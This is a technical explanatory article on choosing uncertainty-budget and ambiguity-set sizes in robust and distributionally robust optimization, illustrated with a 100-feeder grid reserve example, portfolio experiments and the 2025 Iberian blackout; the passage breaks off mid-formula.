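# Choosing the size of the uncertainty budget in safety-critical decisions

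## The size of an uncertainty budget and the decision it changes

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for choosing an action before the facts that determine its outcome are known. The planner draws up a set of bad cases and picks the action that does best if the worst of them occurs. Grid operators use it to schedule generators, and fund managers use it to hedge portfolios. Someone has to decide how far the set extends, usually by choosing a single number. The number may be a cap on how many quantities go wrong together (the budget Γ), a distance around an estimated probability distribution (the radius), or the fraction of worst outcomes that the planner averages over (the tail level α, used in conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR). "Size parameter" is the general name for any such number, and "uncertainty budget" is a looser one.

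### One hundred feeders

Suppose a grid operator supplies a city through 100 feeders, the lines that carry power from substations to neighborhoods. In the coming hour, each feeder may draw up to 1 MW more or less than forecast. The operator must buy reserve, generating capacity held ready, before it knows the actual demand. Reserve costs €10 per MW, and each megawatt of unserved demand costs €5,000.

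If the forecast were exactly right, the best purchase would be nothing, so zero reserve is the *nominal decision*. A reserve of 100 MW covers everything that the feeders can do. To describe the choices in between, let the operator plan for every hour in which total demand exceeds the forecast by at most $s$ megawatts. These hours form the *uncertainty set*, and $s$ is its size parameter. With reserve $r$ and an actual excess of $d$, the cost in euros is

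$$f(d,r) = 10\,r + 5000\,\max(0,\ d-r).$$

The *min-max decision* is the reserve whose worst cost over the set is lowest:

$$r^*(s) = \arg\min_{r}\ \max_{d \le s}\ f(d,r).$$

The worst hour in the set is always the one with $d = s$. While $r$ is below $s$, another megawatt costs €10 and saves €5,000 in that hour, so the operator keeps buying. Once $r$ reaches $s$, more reserve saves nothing, so $r^*(s) = s$. Choosing a size is therefore the same as choosing a reserve, from the nominal decision at size zero to complete cover at size 100. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, write the general problem in the same form, with a family of sets that grows with a single parameter.

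Two quantities describe the effect of a given budget size. The *price of robustness* is how much worse the protected decision does than the nominal one when the forecast is right; here it is €10 times $s$. *Miscoverage* is the probability that the outcome lies outside the uncertainty set. To calculate it, the operator needs probabilities for the outcomes, so suppose that each feeder independently ends up 1 MW above or below its forecast with equal probability.

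| Size $s$, and so reserve (MW) | Price of robustness (€ per hour) | Miscoverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46% |
| 10 | 100 | 14% |
| 20 | 200 | 1.8% |
| 30 | 300 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

Feeders that run high mostly cancel out those that run low, so 30 MW is enough in all but about one hour in 1,100. The other 70 MW cost more than twice as much as the first 30 and add very little protection. The last 2 MW are needed only if all 100 feeders run high at once, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

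The subject nevertheless started with full protection. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, replaced the usual fixed inequalities with a containment condition. Each activity's data may lie anywhere in a given convex set, and a decision is permissible only if it respects the resource limits for every combination of those data. For the grid operator, this means planning for every feeder to be at its worst at once, which requires 100 MW. There is no size to choose beyond the ranges themselves. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, credit Soyster with the modern form of the robust problem and say that it was long neglected, until the late 1990s. They also give the standard complaint that treating every case in the set alike and considering only the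 worst can make a method too conservative to use.

### Risk, ambiguity and events outside the model

The 1.8% in the table is only as reliable as the coin-toss odds behind it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines the ways such odds can be inadequate. *Risk* is uncertainty about outcomes under one fully specified probability distribution. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which distribution in a set is correct, assuming the set contains the correct one. *Misspecification* is the further possibility that the set does not contain the correct distribution.

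If the coin-toss odds are taken as true, the operator faces only risk. But if each feeder's chance of running high could be anything from 50% to 60%, the operator may need a larger reserve. At 60%, the average excess is 20 MW, so a 20 MW reserve fails in 46% of hours, and the operator needs 40 MW to bring the failure rate back under 2%. Correlation between feeders matters even more. If a heat wave drives them all up or down together, each feeder still runs high half the time, but the total excess is 100 MW half the time, so buying Soyster's 100 MW reserve is sensible. An operator who has only feeder-by-feeder records cannot tell this city from the one in the table.

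Kuhn and colleagues trace the distinction between risk and ambiguity to Keynes and Knight, who both published in 1921. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment made it widely known. In it, many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over an urn with an unknown mixture. In 2023 Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, extended the experiment to misspecification. They offered 125 students bets that paid €20 or nothing on the color of a card. For one deck, the students knew that the share of black cards was one of two figures, but not how likely each was. For another, they knew that one of the two figures was likely to be right, but that the share could also be something else. On average, the students would give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid the ambiguity, and a further 5.3% to avoid the possibility that neither figure was right. A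 follow-up with risk professionals supported the main conclusions. These experiments measure how much people dislike each kind of uncertainty, not how much protection a grid should have.

Of the usual size parameters, the tail level deals with risk. It takes one distribution as given and sets how far into its bad end the planner looks. An operator who averages over the worst 5% of hours still relies on the assumed odds, so if the odds are wrong, the average is too. The radius deals with ambiguity by letting the odds vary within a stated distance of the estimate. The budget Γ also handles unknown odds, but it needs only the range of each feeder and limits how many feeders may reach the top of their range together. It yields a probability only with an added assumption such as independence. Risk and ambiguity are less distinct mathematically than this description suggests. As Kuhn and colleagues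 explain, a large class of risk measures can be rewritten as worst-case averages over a set of distributions, so the same calculation can serve a planner who trusts the odds and dislikes bad outcomes or one who doubts the odds.

Misspecification has a formal treatment too. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set $Q$ of models that the decision maker takes seriously but fears are all wrong. Their criterion ranks an action $a$ by

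$$\min_{p}\Big\{\, \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p\,\|\,q) \Big\},$$

where $u$ is the utility of the result and $R$ is relative entropy, a measure of how far the distribution $p$ is from the model $q$. The minimum runs over all distributions, including those outside $Q$, but a distribution counts for less the farther it lies from every model in $Q$. A very large $\lambda$ brings back the ordinary worst case over $Q$, and a small one expresses strong distrust of the models. So $\lambda$ is one more size parameter that somebody has to set. It also has a limit that no setting removes: relative entropy is infinite whenever $p$ gives some probability to an event that $q$ treats as impossible. The criterion can reach worse odds for the listed events. It cannot add events to the list.

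Events missing from the list are a separate problem, which *Types of uncertainty* calls state space uncertainty and Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call limited awareness. Steele and Stefánsson's example is a conservationist who wonders whether to release a moth against an invasive cactus. She weighs two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it will not, and never considers that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Better odds for her two possibilities would not have helped her. (When Australia tried this in the 1920s the moth did destroy the cactus; other imported predators turned out worse.)

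On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), a preliminary account by a US electricity research institute, lists enough reserve for a 2 GW event, the equivalent of two nuclear units. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by the association of European transmission operators, the collapse began with three large disconnections in Spain within about 20 seconds, of 355, 727 and 928 MW. The total of 2,010 MW (EPRI's early figure was 2.2 GW) was very close to the event the reserve was meant to cover. But the generators had disconnected because the voltage was too high. Once disconnected, they stopped absorbing reactive power, the component of alternating-current power that governs voltage, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Extra megawatts do not correct high voltage. The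 automatic disconnection of customers, a defense against falling frequency, worked but could not stop the collapse either. The panel calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

Engineers knew about overvoltage, and the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, planned for it separately. Red Eléctrica (2025), an interested party, reports that its calculations for the day assumed, as always, that every generator would meet its legal duties on voltage control, and that some did not. The expert panel also found that some conventional plants had diverged from the requirements. The calculations therefore did not cover a day on which plants fail in those duties, however generous their margins. In the feeder example, too, raising $s$ from 20 to 100 adds worse hours of the same sort but never a voltage problem.

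### Why the size is hard to choose

In the feeder calculation, any penalty above €10 gives $r^*(s) = s$, so the €5,000 penalty does not affect the reserve once $s$ is fixed. A district of hospitals and a district of empty warehouses with the same $s$ get the same reserve. The planner therefore has to account for the harm done by a blackout when choosing $s$. In more complex problems the penalty does not drop out so completely, but the planner still chooses a size first, and the optimization then returns the best decision for that size.

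Zhou and Zhu observe that planners mostly supply a conventional figure such as 95% coverage, or tune the size against simulations of the past, which are unreliable when data are scarce. *Compromise Solutions for Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Variable-Sized Uncertainty* (2016) describes determining the size as "usually outside his expertise" for the decision maker. In *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization*, Chassein and Goerigk (2016) instead leave the size open and look for the smallest collection of decisions that contains a min-max decision for every possible size. If a few decisions cover all sizes, the planner has a short list to choose from. For the feeders, each size has its own best reserve, so the list includes every number from 0 to 100 and the operator still has to choose a size.

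A coverage figure also does not show how well a decision will perform. Suppose the operator instead plans for hours in which at most 20 feeders run 1 MW high and the rest stay at or below forecast. The min-max reserve is still 20 MW. Under the coin-toss odds, though, about 50 feeders run high in a typical hour, so almost every hour falls outside this set and miscoverage is close to 100%. The reserve still fails in only 1.8% of hours, because the low feeders offset the high ones. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result from its experiments. Very small radii gave the best trade-offs between average and worst-case results, but the sets with those radii contained none of the test scenarios, so the formal guarantee did not apply to any of them. The paper concludes that the size of a set gives no intuitive insight into how well the resulting decision performs.

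A direct check is *out-of-sample* performance, meaning results on data not used to make the decision. The operator might set its reserve from last year's hours and count the shortages in this year's. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, ran a related test on an investor who divides money among ten risky assets and cash using 300 past monthly returns. They built robust portfolios with three kinds of set, governed by an ellipsoid's radius, a budget Γ and a tail level, at 200 sizes each, and compared them with portfolios that an exact probabilistic method had fitted to the same returns. On the original data the exact method did best, though its chance of a loss was at most 2 to 3 percentage points below that of the better robust portfolios. When they disturbed each return at random by up to 1%, the exact portfolios' chance of a loss rose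 by as much as 5 to 6 points. With disturbances of up to 2%, in every comparison at least one robust portfolio beat the exact one. The budgeted portfolios, which had looked too cautious on the original data, hardly changed. The disturbances were large relative to the expected monthly returns, which were only about 0.4% to 1.3%, and the published figures come from a single random trial, which Bertsimas and colleagues describe as typical.

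The ranking of those portfolios depended on the kind of disturbance as well as on the sizes. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which a decision protected by a budgeted set is less robust than the unprotected one when a different family of sets is used to measure robustness. A size therefore has meaning only within its own family, and finding out whether a Γ of 20 is more cautious than a radius of 0.2 requires testing both decisions on the same cases.

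## Budgeted uncertainty sets: how many quantities may go wrong at once

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim made Soyster's full protection adjustable. They kept the range of each uncertain quantity but capped the total deviation across all of them at a budget, Γ. The budgeted set remains one of the most popular uncertainty sets in practice, according to *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026). If the uncertain quantities vary independently, the set guarantees a limit on how often a protected decision will fail.

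### The model

In the linear constraint $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$, $x$ is the decision and $b$ is a limit such as a capacity. Of the coefficients $a_j$, $n$ are uncertain, and each of these lies within $\hat a_j$ of its forecast $\bar a_j$. The variable $z_j$, between 0 and 1, is coefficient $j$'s deviation in the harmful direction as a fraction of $\hat a_j$. Bertsimas and Sim require these fractions to add up to at most Γ. A Γ of 24.3 therefore lets 24 coefficients reach their worst values and one more go 30% of the way. A Γ of zero gives the nominal decision, and a Γ of $n$ gives Soyster's.

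The most harm that the deviations can do within the budget is the *protection function*:

$$\beta(x,\Gamma)=\max\Big\{\sum_j \hat a_j|x_j|\,z_j \;:\; \sum_j z_j\le\Gamma,\ 0\le z_j\le 1\Big\}.$$

The robust constraint is then $\sum_j \bar a_j x_j+\beta(x,\Gamma)\le b$. For the 100 feeders, every deviation is 1 MW and counts equally, so the protection function equals Γ and the operator buys Γ megawatts of reserve. If instead ten feeders serve factories and may deviate by 5.5 MW each, while the other 90 may deviate by only 0.5 MW each, the largest possible excess is still 100 MW. With a Γ of 24.3, the worst case puts all ten factory feeders and 14.3 of the small ones at full deviation, so the operator needs 55 + 7 = 62 MW.

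A maximum inside a constraint is awkward to compute with, because each candidate decision has its own worst case. Bertsimas and Sim removed it with linear programming duality, the theorem that pairs a linear maximization with a minimization that has the same optimal value. Here the paired problem is

$$\beta(x,\Gamma)=\min\Big\{\Gamma\pi+\sum_j p_j \;:\; \pi+p_j\ge \hat a_j|x_j|,\ \pi\ge 0,\ p_j\ge 0\Big\}.$$

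The variable $\pi$ is a threshold counted once for each unit of budget, and $p_j$ is the amount by which coefficient $j$'s effect exceeds that threshold. In the factory city, $\pi$ is 0.5 and $p_j$ is 5 for each factory feeder, which gives 24.3 × 0.5 + 10 × 5 = 62 MW again. The solver does not need to find the minimum, because the true worst case is never larger than the total given by any permissible $\pi$ and $p_j$. If that total keeps the constraint within its limit, the worst case does too. The $\pi$ and $p_j$ become extra variables, and the problem stays linear.

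For problems such as choosing a route, *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) describes a further shortcut, which is to try the possible values of $\pi$ one by one. This replaces the robust problem with roughly $n$ problems of the original type, so a planner who can solve the original problem quickly can usually solve the robust one too.

### From a budget to a probability

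Bertsimas and Sim's guarantees bound the probability that the constraint fails, which can be far lower than the probability that the true values fall outside the uncertainty set. The guarantees require each uncertain quantity to stay within its range, be distributed symmetrically around its forecast and be independent of the others. The distributions can otherwise take any form.

The argument starts from the coefficients that the worst case uses. Write $w_j=\hat a_j|x_j|$ for the largest effect of coefficient $j$ and $\eta_j$, between −1 and 1, for the deviation that actually occurs, as a fraction of the range. Suppose Γ is a whole number. The decision has room for the Γ largest effects, so the constraint fails only if $\sum_j w_j\eta_j$ exceeds their sum. Dividing by the smallest of those Γ effects and rearranging shows that a failure requires

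$$\sum_j \gamma_j\eta_j>\Gamma,\qquad 0\le\gamma_j\le 1.$$

So $n$ independent terms, each centered on zero and no larger than 1, would have to add up to more than Γ. For any $\theta>0$, the probability of this is at most $e^{-\theta\Gamma}$ times the expected value of $e^{\theta\sum_j\gamma_j\eta_j}$. Independence splits that expected value into a product of $n$ factors, each at most $e^{\theta^2/2}$. Setting $\theta=\Gamma/n$ gives the first bound:

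$$P(\text{violation})\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right).$$

To keep the 100 feeders' failure rate below 1%, this bound asks for a Γ of 30.3. Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound by comparing the deviations with coin tosses:

$$B(n,\Gamma)=\frac{1}{2^n}\left[(1-\mu)\binom{n}{\lfloor\nu\rfloor}+\sum_{l=\lfloor\nu\rfloor+1}^{n}\binom{n}{l}\right],\qquad \nu=\frac{\Gamma+n}{2},\quad \mu=\nu-\lfloor\nu\rfloor.$$

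This bound is the probability that $n$ fair tosses, scored +1 and −1, total at least Γ, with interpolation between possible totals. Deviations of equal size with signs set by fair coin tosses can attain it, so no smaller bound holds for every symmetric distribution. For large $n$ it is close to $1-\Phi\big((\Gamma-1)/\sqrt n\big)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this approximation to 1% gives Γ ≈ 1 + 2.33√$n$, up to the maximum of $n$.

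| Uncertain coefficients $n$ | Γ for a violation probability under 1% | Share of $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

The required budget grows with the square root of $n$, the number of uncertain quantities, so a large system needs protection against only a small fraction of them going wrong at once. A small system may need protection against all of them. For example, if five quantities each go wrong independently with probability one half, like coin tosses, all five go wrong together about 3% of the time, so keeping the failure rate under 1% requires a budget of five.

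For the even city, the operator buys 24.3 MW for €243 an hour, compared with €303 under the first bound and €1,000 for Soyster's reserve. If the coin-toss odds are right, the 24.3 MW reserve fails in 0.6% of hours, which is below the guaranteed 1% because the total excess moves in steps of 2 MW and the bound interpolates between them.

### The price of protection in three experiments

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a knapsack problem, the standard model for loading the most valuable cargo within a weight limit. They had 200 items, a capacity of 4,000 units and weights that could differ from forecast by up to 10%. The best load without protection was worth 5,592. Full protection cut that to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With a Γ of 36.8, the load lost 1.54% of its value and had at most a 0.57% chance of exceeding the limit. The loss was small because the deviations were small. Covering 37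 items takes up roughly 100 units of capacity, which the planner can free by leaving out about four of the least valuable items.

Bertsimas and Sim's portfolio experiment shows what can happen when Γ keeps rising. An investor divides money among 150 stocks whose expected returns run from 15% to 20%, and the stocks with higher expected returns have wider ranges. The investor maximizes the return guaranteed for every outcome in the budgeted set. The table is calculated from the published formulas for the returns and ranges. Its last column assumes, as their simulations did, that each stock's return is at the top or bottom of its range.

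| Γ | Holdings | Guaranteed return within the set | Expected return | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The riskiest stock | 20.0% | 20.0% | 29.0 |
| 20 | All 150 stocks | 14.7% | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| 40 | All 150 stocks | 12.7% | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| 41 to 150 | The safest stock | 12.7% | 15.0% | 2.4 |

With Γ at 20 or 40, the investor holds every stock, with less money in the riskier ones. Near a Γ of 41, the investor moves everything into a single stock, the same one Soyster's method chooses. So many stocks now fall together in the worst case that diversification no longer helps, and the investor does better with the stock whose own worst case is best. The expected return drops by almost two percentage points and the spread nearly doubles, while the guaranteed return hardly changes. The single stock earns its minimum of 12.7% half the time. If the stocks are independent,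 the diversified portfolio does that badly in fewer than one in a thousand trials. If they all fall together, however, the diversified portfolio earns only 1.4% and the single stock is the better choice. Whether a Γ above 41 is cautious or reckless therefore depends on how the stocks move together, which Γ does not measure.

In the third experiment, partial protection worsened the optimal value almost as much as full protection. The experiment used PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (Tanaka, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which slight changes to the data made the optimal solutions of NETLIB problems violate their constraints, so these problems do need some protection. Bertsimas and Sim let the imprecisely known coefficients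 in PILOT4's inequalities vary by up to 2%. Full protection worsened the optimal value by 7.1%, and accepting a violation probability of up to 2.3% per constraint still worsened it by 6.9%. No constraint had more than 29 uncertain coefficients, and a constraint with 29 needs a Γ of 13.5, nearly half of them, for a violation probability of 1%. When a few large terms dominate a constraint, protecting half the terms worsens the optimal value about as much as protecting them all.

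A problem like PILOT4 also has many constraints, and each bound covers only one. In *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021) add the individual bounds to limit the chance that any constraint is violated. In their example, a company decides which of ten facilities to build for 50 customers with uncertain demand, and each facility has a capacity constraint. For small budgets, the ten bounds added up to more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the chance of a shortage in any of ten separate cities like the even one to at most 1%, an operator would have to hold each city to 0.1%. That raises Γ from 24.3 to 31.9 in every city.

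### When the feeders move together

The guarantee assumes that demand varies independently across feeders. If a heat wave drives demand on all 100 feeders up or down together, the 24.3 MW reserve fails half the time instead of less than 1% of the time. Each failure leaves 75.7 MW of demand unserved, at a cost of about €380,000 an hour.

Much weaker correlations between feeders also make the reserve fail more often. If the deviations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 MW and every pair of feeders has correlation $\theta$, the variance of the total is $100+9{,}900\,\theta$. The second term has a large coefficient because there are many pairs. At a correlation of 0.1, the reserve of 24.3 MW fails in about 23% of hours, and the operator needs 77 MW to bring the failure rate back to 1%. At 0.01, which would be hard to detect in the records of any two feeders, the 24.3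 MW reserve fails in about 4% of hours.

The other assumptions matter less or are easier to check. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet prove the exponential bound without assuming symmetry, as long as each deviation averages zero. A biased forecast breaks the bound. If each feeder runs high 60% of the time, the same reserve fails in about 30% of hours. But an operator can find that bias in the records of individual feeders.

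Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet also derive a weaker guarantee that holds when the quantities may depend on each other in any way. The exponent shrinks from $\Gamma^2/2n$ to $\Gamma^2/2n^2$, so a 1% guarantee requires a budget proportional to $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. For the feeders, that budget is 303, about three times the budget for full protection. The bound is too loose to be useful here, since it allows a 61% chance of failure even at $\Gamma = 100$, where the reserve cannot fail.

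Knowing that the feeders are uncorrelated helps little. Given only the averages and a limit on covariance, another of their bounds leads to a Γ of 99.5. This high value partly reflects a real possibility, since all 100 feeders could peak together in one hour out of 101 and nearly cancel out in the rest, and their average correlation would still be about zero. An operator could therefore find no correlation in the data and still need almost all of Soyster's reserve.

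Bertsimas and Sim's repair is to model the shared causes directly. They write each coefficient as

$$a_j=\bar a_j+\sum_k \eta_k\,g_{kj},$$

where the $\eta_k$ are independent sources of uncertainty and $g_{kj}$ is the effect of source $k$ on coefficient $j$. The budget now limits how many sources may reach their worst values. Their example is a portfolio in which a few economic factors drive the returns of all the assets. If weather is the only source, a Γ of 1 already calls for the full 100 MW.

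In a more realistic mixed case, the weather moves every feeder by 0.4 MW in the same direction, and each feeder also varies by 0.6 MW on its own. There are now 101 sources of uncertainty, and a 1% guarantee needs a Γ of 24.4. The worst case uses one unit of that budget on the weather, which accounts for 40 MW, and the remaining 23.4 units on individual feeders, which account for 14 MW. A reserve of 54 MW fails in about 0.5% of hours, while a reserve of 24.3 MW would fail in almost half of them.

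The repair depends on someone identifying the shared causes and estimating their effects. A budget set by assuming that generators fail independently would have given almost no weight to the chain of disconnections in the Iberian blackout.

### Ellipsoidal sets

The main alternative to a cap on the sum of the deviations is a cap on the sum of their squares, $\sum_j z_j^2\le\Omega^2$. The resulting set is an ellipsoid, and its size parameter is Ω. The protection it requires is

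$$\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j(\hat a_j x_j)^2}.$$

Bertsimas and colleagues report in their 2011 survey that the probability of violation is at most $\exp(-\Omega^2/2)$ when the deviations are independent, bounded and symmetric. This bound does not depend on the number of uncertain quantities, so an Ω of 3.03 limits the probability of violation to about 1% whether there are five quantities or five thousand.

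The difference between the two bounds has a geometric explanation. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet show that the violation probability is at most $\exp(-\rho^2/2)$, where $\rho$ is the radius of the largest sphere, centered on the forecast, that fits inside the set. With deviations measured as fractions of their ranges, this radius is Ω for the ellipsoid. For the budgeted set their formula gives $\Gamma/\sqrt n$, because its flat faces come closest to the center in the directions where all the quantities move by equal amounts. An Ω of 3.03 therefore gives the same guarantee as a Γ of 30.3 across 100 feeders, and in the even city both require 30.3 MW.

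The two sets differ in the factory city, where the ellipsoid needs 55 MW for a 1% guarantee and the budgeted set needs 62 MW, even with the sharper binomial bound. Under coin-toss odds, about 41 MW would be enough. The budgeted set counts a factory feeder and a small one as one unit each, and the worst case always starts with the factories. The ellipsoid accounts for how the variation is spread across the feeders. It can also be stretched in the directions in which quantities tend to move together, which often makes it less conservative than independent ranges, as Tanaka and colleagues note.

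The drawback is that the square root turns a linear problem into a second-order cone problem. Solvers handle such problems well on their own, but less easily when they include many yes-or-no decisions, such as which generators to start. A planner with a large scheduling problem may reasonably accept the extra 7 MW to keep the model linear.

A plain ellipsoid can also extend into values that cannot occur. Tanaka and colleagues consider quantities that are always positive, such as prices or electricity demand. Suppose four solar farms are each expected to produce 10 MW with a standard deviation of 4 MW. Once the size of an ellipsoid scaled by those standard deviations exceeds 5, it contains a case in which all four farms produce negative power. No plan can meet a positive demand from those farms in that case, so the robust problem has no solution. If the planner is instead maximizing revenue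 from uncertain prices, the protected decision is to do nothing. To keep impossible values out of the set, Tanaka and colleagues measure each deviation by $t-\ln t-1$, where $t$ is the ratio of the actual value to the forecast. This measure grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero, so a set of any finite size contains only positive values.

### Fitting the budget to the decision

In Bertsimas and Sim's table, $n$ is the number of uncertain coefficients in the problem. In many problems the decision uses only a few of them, and then the table gives a larger budget than the guarantee needs. *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty* (Poss, 2013) shows this on a road map of Iowa with 2,684 segments, each of which could cost up to nine times its normal amount. With that many uncertain costs, a 1% guarantee requires a Γ of about 121. The best route uses fewer segments than that,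 so the budget covers every segment on it and the result is identical to Soyster's.

Poss lets the budget depend on the decision instead. For a route with $k$ segments, he sets Γ to the value that $k$ uncertain costs require, for example $\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ for a violation probability of $\varepsilon$. The probability guarantee is the same as with the fixed budget. At 1% risk, the guaranteed cost of the Iowa route was 408% of the cost without uncertainty under the fixed budget and 310% under the varying budget. At 10% risk, the figures were 407% and 246%. Across his two applications, road networks and the design of failure-resistant communication networks, the savings ranged from under 1% to 40%. The exact version took several minutes to solve, compared with seconds for the fixed budget, but a linear approximation achieved nearly all of the saving in about twice the fixed budget's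 time.

A planner can also keep the fixed budget and check the decision afterward. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet give a second bound that uses the margin the decision actually leaves:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\text{margin})^2}{2\sum_j(\hat a_jx_j)^2}\right).$$

For the factory city's 62 MW reserve, this comes to 0.3%. The operator asked for 1%, so they have more protection than intended and could reduce the reserve. The check assumes independence too, so it cannot detect a shared cause.

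Sometimes a larger budget has no effect on the decision, as with the portfolio once Γ exceeds 41. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2019), in *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization*, found the same effect when scheduling generation for a 24-node test grid with four wind farms. In their model the worst case is too much wind, because the operator pays a penalty for every megawatt the grid cannot absorb. The grid can absorb only a limited amount of wind because conventional plants cannot run below their minimum output. Beyond that limit, raising Γ increases the worst-case penalty but leaves the schedule unchanged. Their method first calculates the limit and then applies the budget only within it. Without this calculation, a planner could raise Γ from 3 to 4 and report more protection even though the schedule had not changed.

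These refinements all take the forecasts and ranges as given, but doubling the width of each range doubles the reserve that a Γ of 24.3 provides. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, write that how to build budgeted sets from data in a principled way is still "largely unknown", after more than 20 years of research on them. They choose the base values, the ranges and Γ together, so that the resulting decision's worst cost over the recorded cases stays within a calculated factor of the best achievable (1.56 in their small illustration). The guarantee covers the recorded cases, so a planner who wants protection against worse ones has to add it separately.

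## The radius of a set of probability distributions

The budget Γ starts from a range for each uncertain quantity. A planner with past records can start from those instead. *Distributionally robust optimization* begins with an estimated distribution, usually the one that gives each of $N$ records a probability of $1/N$, and gathers every distribution within a chosen distance of it. This ambiguity set is a ball, and the distance is its radius. The planner then picks the decision $x$ with the lowest average cost under the worst distribution in the ball:

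$$\min_x\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)],$$

where $\ell(x,Z)$ is the cost of $x$ when the uncertain quantities turn out to be $Z$.

Setting the radius to zero means trusting the records completely and choosing the decision that scores best on them. That decision tends to do worse on new data, because part of its score usually comes from chance features of the records. Kuhn and colleagues note that decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse and statisticians call it overfitting.

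Planning for the worst distribution in a set predates the use of a ball to define that set. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set of distributions with a given mean and variance stays large even when the planner knows both exactly, because very different distributions share them. A ball can shrink to a single distribution as records accumulate, so its radius can depend on how much data the planner has.

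### Moving probability and reweighting cases

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. Kuhn and colleagues compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another at the lowest transport cost. In symbols,

$$W_1(P,\hat P)=\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\|Z-\hat Z\|\big],$$

where γ ranges over the transport plans, the joint distributions that have $P$ and $\hat P$ as their two margins. For the grid operator with 100 feeders, a radius of 1 MW on total excess demand allows every recorded hour to be 1 MW worse. It also allows 1% of the probability to move by 100 MW. The ball therefore contains hours worse than any on record.

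A *φ-divergence* compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same case:

$$D_\phi(P,\hat P)=\sum_i \hat p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\right),$$

where φ is a convex function that equals zero when the ratio is 1. Choosing $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $(s-1)^2$ gives the Pearson chi-square divergence. Like relative entropy, the chi-square divergence is infinite for any distribution that includes a case missing from the records, so a ball of either kind holds only reweightings of the recorded cases, whatever its radius. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, warn that this restriction could hurt performance on new data.

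Some other divergences stay finite for unseen cases. Examples are total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and the likelihood divergence, which is relative entropy with the two distributions swapped. Much of the literature still adds a condition that excludes unseen cases. Without that condition, these divergences treat all unseen cases alike, so an hour 1 MW beyond the worst on record is no farther away than one 76 MW beyond it.

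Suppose the operator has 100 recorded hours, in which the largest excess was 24 MW, and knows that the excess cannot be more than 100 MW. With a radius of zero, it buys 24 MW of reserve, because each megawatt up to that level costs €10 and prevents a €5,000 loss in at least 1% of hours, an expected saving of at least €50.

| Ball around the 100 records | What the radius allows | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
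| Relative entropy | New weights on the recorded hours | 24 MW at every radius |
| Total variation, unseen cases admitted | A share of the probability moves to any possible value | 24 MW up to a radius of 0.2%, then 100 MW |
| Wasserstein | Probability moves, limited by average distance | 24 MW up to a radius of 0.152 MW, then 100 MW |

The worst distribution in the Wasserstein ball moves probability from the 24 MW record to 100 MW, a distance of 76 MW, so a radius of ε can give the extreme hour a probability of ε/76. Reserve against that hour is worth buying once its probability exceeds 1 in 500, the ratio of the €10 reserve price to the €5,000 penalty for unserved demand. Above the corresponding radius of 0.152 MW, the operator goes straight from covering the worst recorded hour to Soyster's full protection. Unlike with a fixed Γ, the penalty affects this decision, and doubling it halves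 the radius at which the jump occurs.

The worst distribution in this example adds a single spike at 100 MW. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, object that the worst cases in many common ambiguity sets are similarly concentrated on a few points, even when the true distribution is spread out. They propose minimizing a weighted average, with weight $1-\theta$ on the average cost in the records and $\theta$ on the worst average cost over the set. With $\theta$ at one half, the operator's jump remains but comes at a radius of 0.304 MW instead of 0.152 MW. The operator also now has two size parameters to choose.

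The upper limit of 100 MW also matters more than it may seem. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the standard formula for the worst average cost over a Wasserstein ball. With equal weights on the records $z_j$, it is

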